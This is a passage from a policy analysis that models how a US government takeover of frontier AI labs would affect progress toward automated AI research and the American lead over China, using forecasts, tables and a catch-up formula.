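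*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) also gives compute and labour roughly equal weight, and its reasoning allows a rough check of that weighting. Cotra starts from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast in the past year as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason they were still improving at that pace. With equal weights, she calculates that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Staff informally report about 12 times. The two figures are close, which slightly supports equal weights, but Cotra calls her number very uncertain, and people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

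AI agents also make it harder to estimate the effect of losing researchers. If each researcher directs a set of agents, losing 30 percent of the researchers still removes about 30 percent of the labour. If the agents can work alone, the project could run more of them on its pooled chips and lose little labour. The theoretical model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes something in between. AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, but the tasks complement each other, so those that still need a human can delay the rest. Under that assumption, the damage depends on whether the people who leave are doing those tasks.

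### How long until AI automates AI research?

Many supporters of a national project want it to be the first to build AI that can do AI research, since that AI could speed up everything else. Forecasts of when such AI will arrive changed a lot in 2026.

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) mainly forecast when an automated coder would arrive, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. At that time, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. This is a more demanding milestone, at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone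 than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

METR's assessment then changed the group's minds. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They took METR's findings to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. Three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November.

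Their methods give different dates. The table converts each date into G for a takeover on January 1, 2027, and adds OpenAI's own target for an automated AI researcher. The last three columns give the most dead time the project could make up.

| Basis for the date | Date | G, months | r = 1.2 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group's full model, fitted to the 1.7 figure | February 2027 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
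| Trend in AI's research judgement | July–September 2027 | 7 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Trend in the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 | 11 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| OpenAI's target | March 2028 | 14 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Trend in staff's self-reported speed-up | Mid-2028 | 17 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 8.5 |

At r = 1.2, near the middle of the earlier estimates, a project that lost three months would miss all of these dates. Most of the earlier government takeovers lost between zero and three months, so some changeovers might be quick enough. On Kokotajlo's August forecast, with the milestone about 24 months away, the same project could have lost four months and still arrived on time.

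The November dates could easily be wrong. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned that their modelling might contain errors. They relied most on METR, which had to leave out a majority of its most informative evidence because Anthropic redacted it. METR also wouldn't have been surprised by a true acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If Tadepalli is right that extra compute explains more than half of the acceleration, AI is contributing less than the forecasters assumed and the milestone is probably further away.

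The table also assumes that the government could act at once. If Congress spent six months debating the takeover while the labs carried on, a milestone in late 2027 would be only five months away when the project began. At r = 1.2, the project could then lose about 25 days and still reach the milestone as soon as the labs would have.

### The lead over China

If the government took over every American lab, there would be no private American labs left to catch up with, and China would be the competitor that mattered. Most estimates of the American lead in 2026 are well under a year. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, put it at about six months in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Dario Amodei usually puts it at 6 to 12 months at most.

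*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* found that the gap had broadly held since July. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October, matched an Anthropic model from June.

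The lead can disappear on a different test. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the same model scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But all these tests compare released models, and the leading American labs have stronger models that they haven't released.

If all the American labs stopped for three months and China kept going at the private American pace, Sullivan's six-month lead would shrink to three. A six-month halt would eliminate it. The project would then regain r − 1 months of lead each month. At r = 1.2, recovering from a three-month halt would take 18 months from the takeover, including the halt itself, and until then China would be closer than before.

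China's pace might also change because of the takeover. Let v be its rate of progress afterwards, where 1 is the rate it would otherwise have had. The time needed to restore the lead becomes:

t = rD ÷ (r − v)

With D = 3 and r = 1.2, a Chinese speed-up of 10 percent doubles the wait from 18 months to 36. If China speeds up by 20 percent, the project never makes up the lost time. Hadshar and Davidson think that centralization in the United States could well prompt China to centralize too, so neither speed-up is far-fetched.

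A takeover could also slow China down. In July, Anthropic said Chinese companies were catching up through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic was arguing for tighter export controls at the time, so it had a reason to stress the threat. But if the claim is right, part of China's speed depends on access to new American models. A project that stopped selling its models would cut off that access, along with its own revenue. If this reduced China's pace by 10 percent, the 18-month wait would fall to 12 months.

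Theft could matter more than any of these rates. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the weights. After such a theft, a six-month lead would be worth very little. Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from, but also expects China to try harder, and can't say which effect would be stronger. If better security prevented a theft, the takeover could protect the lead even if r were below 1.

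### One lab or all of them

The number of labs the government takes over affects both the dead time and the speed. The table shows how long it would take to recover from a three-month halt, using the earlier formula for r and assuming moderate organisational losses and no loss of staff.

| Labs taken | Compute, compared with the largest lab | r | Months to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest lab alone | 1 | 0.75–0.9 | Never |
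| OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.6 | 0.9–1.1 | 33 at best |
| Those two and Google DeepMind | 2.5 | 1.1–1.3 | 13–33 |
| All five large labs | 3.5 | 1.2–1.5 | 9–18 |

If the government took over only one lab, it would have no other lab's resources to pool, so the project could only fall behind. The country would lose much less time than the lab would, because the other companies would keep working. American progress would be delayed by no more than the gap between the seized lab and its closest rival, which is usually a few months at most.

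Taking over all five labs offers the most speed, but if the changeover goes badly, it would halt all American frontier AI development at once. The estimate for five labs is probably too high, because it assumes that merging five organisations wastes no more effort than merging three, and that Meta and SpaceX would lose their AI divisions along with their chips.

The government could reduce the risk by taking over the labs one at a time, so that some were always working. But this would delay the full benefit of pooling them, and the labs still waiting could lose staff and investors.

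### If progress keeps speeding up

The model assumes that the private labs move at a steady pace, but METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled in a year. How this acceleration affects the project depends on its source.

Suppose a lab speeds up only because its own AI gets better at research. After a halt, the project resumes where it stopped and follows the same accelerating path the private labs would have, but r times as fast. Both formulas then give the same number of months as before, but each month contains more progress. At twice the historical pace, a three-month halt gives up what used to be six months of improvement.

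If the acceleration comes from outside, for example from chips that arrive on schedule whether or not the lab is working, losing the first months sets a project back the least, because everyone is still moving slowly. If the outside inputs double the pace every year, a project that loses six months and then works 25 percent faster catches up after about 19 months, instead of the 30 it would need at a constant pace.

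In 2026 the truth was probably between the two. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI could keep accelerating its own development, with no growth in staff or chips, if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Their rough estimate is 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising. Below 15 percent, continued acceleration needs more chips or people, so a project that stopped ordering chips during the changeover would lose some of that acceleration.

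### Which input changes the answer most

Starting from a project with three months of dead time and r = 1.2, the table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Months to catch up |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Two months of dead time | 12 |
| Four months of dead time | 24 |
| r = 1.3 | 13 |
| r = 1.1 | 33 |
| r = 1.05 | 63 |
| r = 1 | Never |
| Outside inputs double everyone's pace each year | 13 |

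The speed factor, r, matters most. At an r of 1.2, each extra month of dead time adds six months to the wait. Lowering r to 1.1 adds 15 months, as much as another two and a half months of dead time would. If r is a little below 1.1, the wait is longer than any of the forecasts for automated research.

The speed factor depends heavily on how much of its potential pace the project keeps under government management. With the compute of the three leading labs and a three-month halt, a project that keeps 90 percent of that pace catches up after about 14 months. One that keeps 80 percent needs about 25 months, and one that keeps 70 percent never catches up. Articles per employee fell by 27 percent at Livermore, and an AI project whose pace fell by the same share would need more than six years to catch up.
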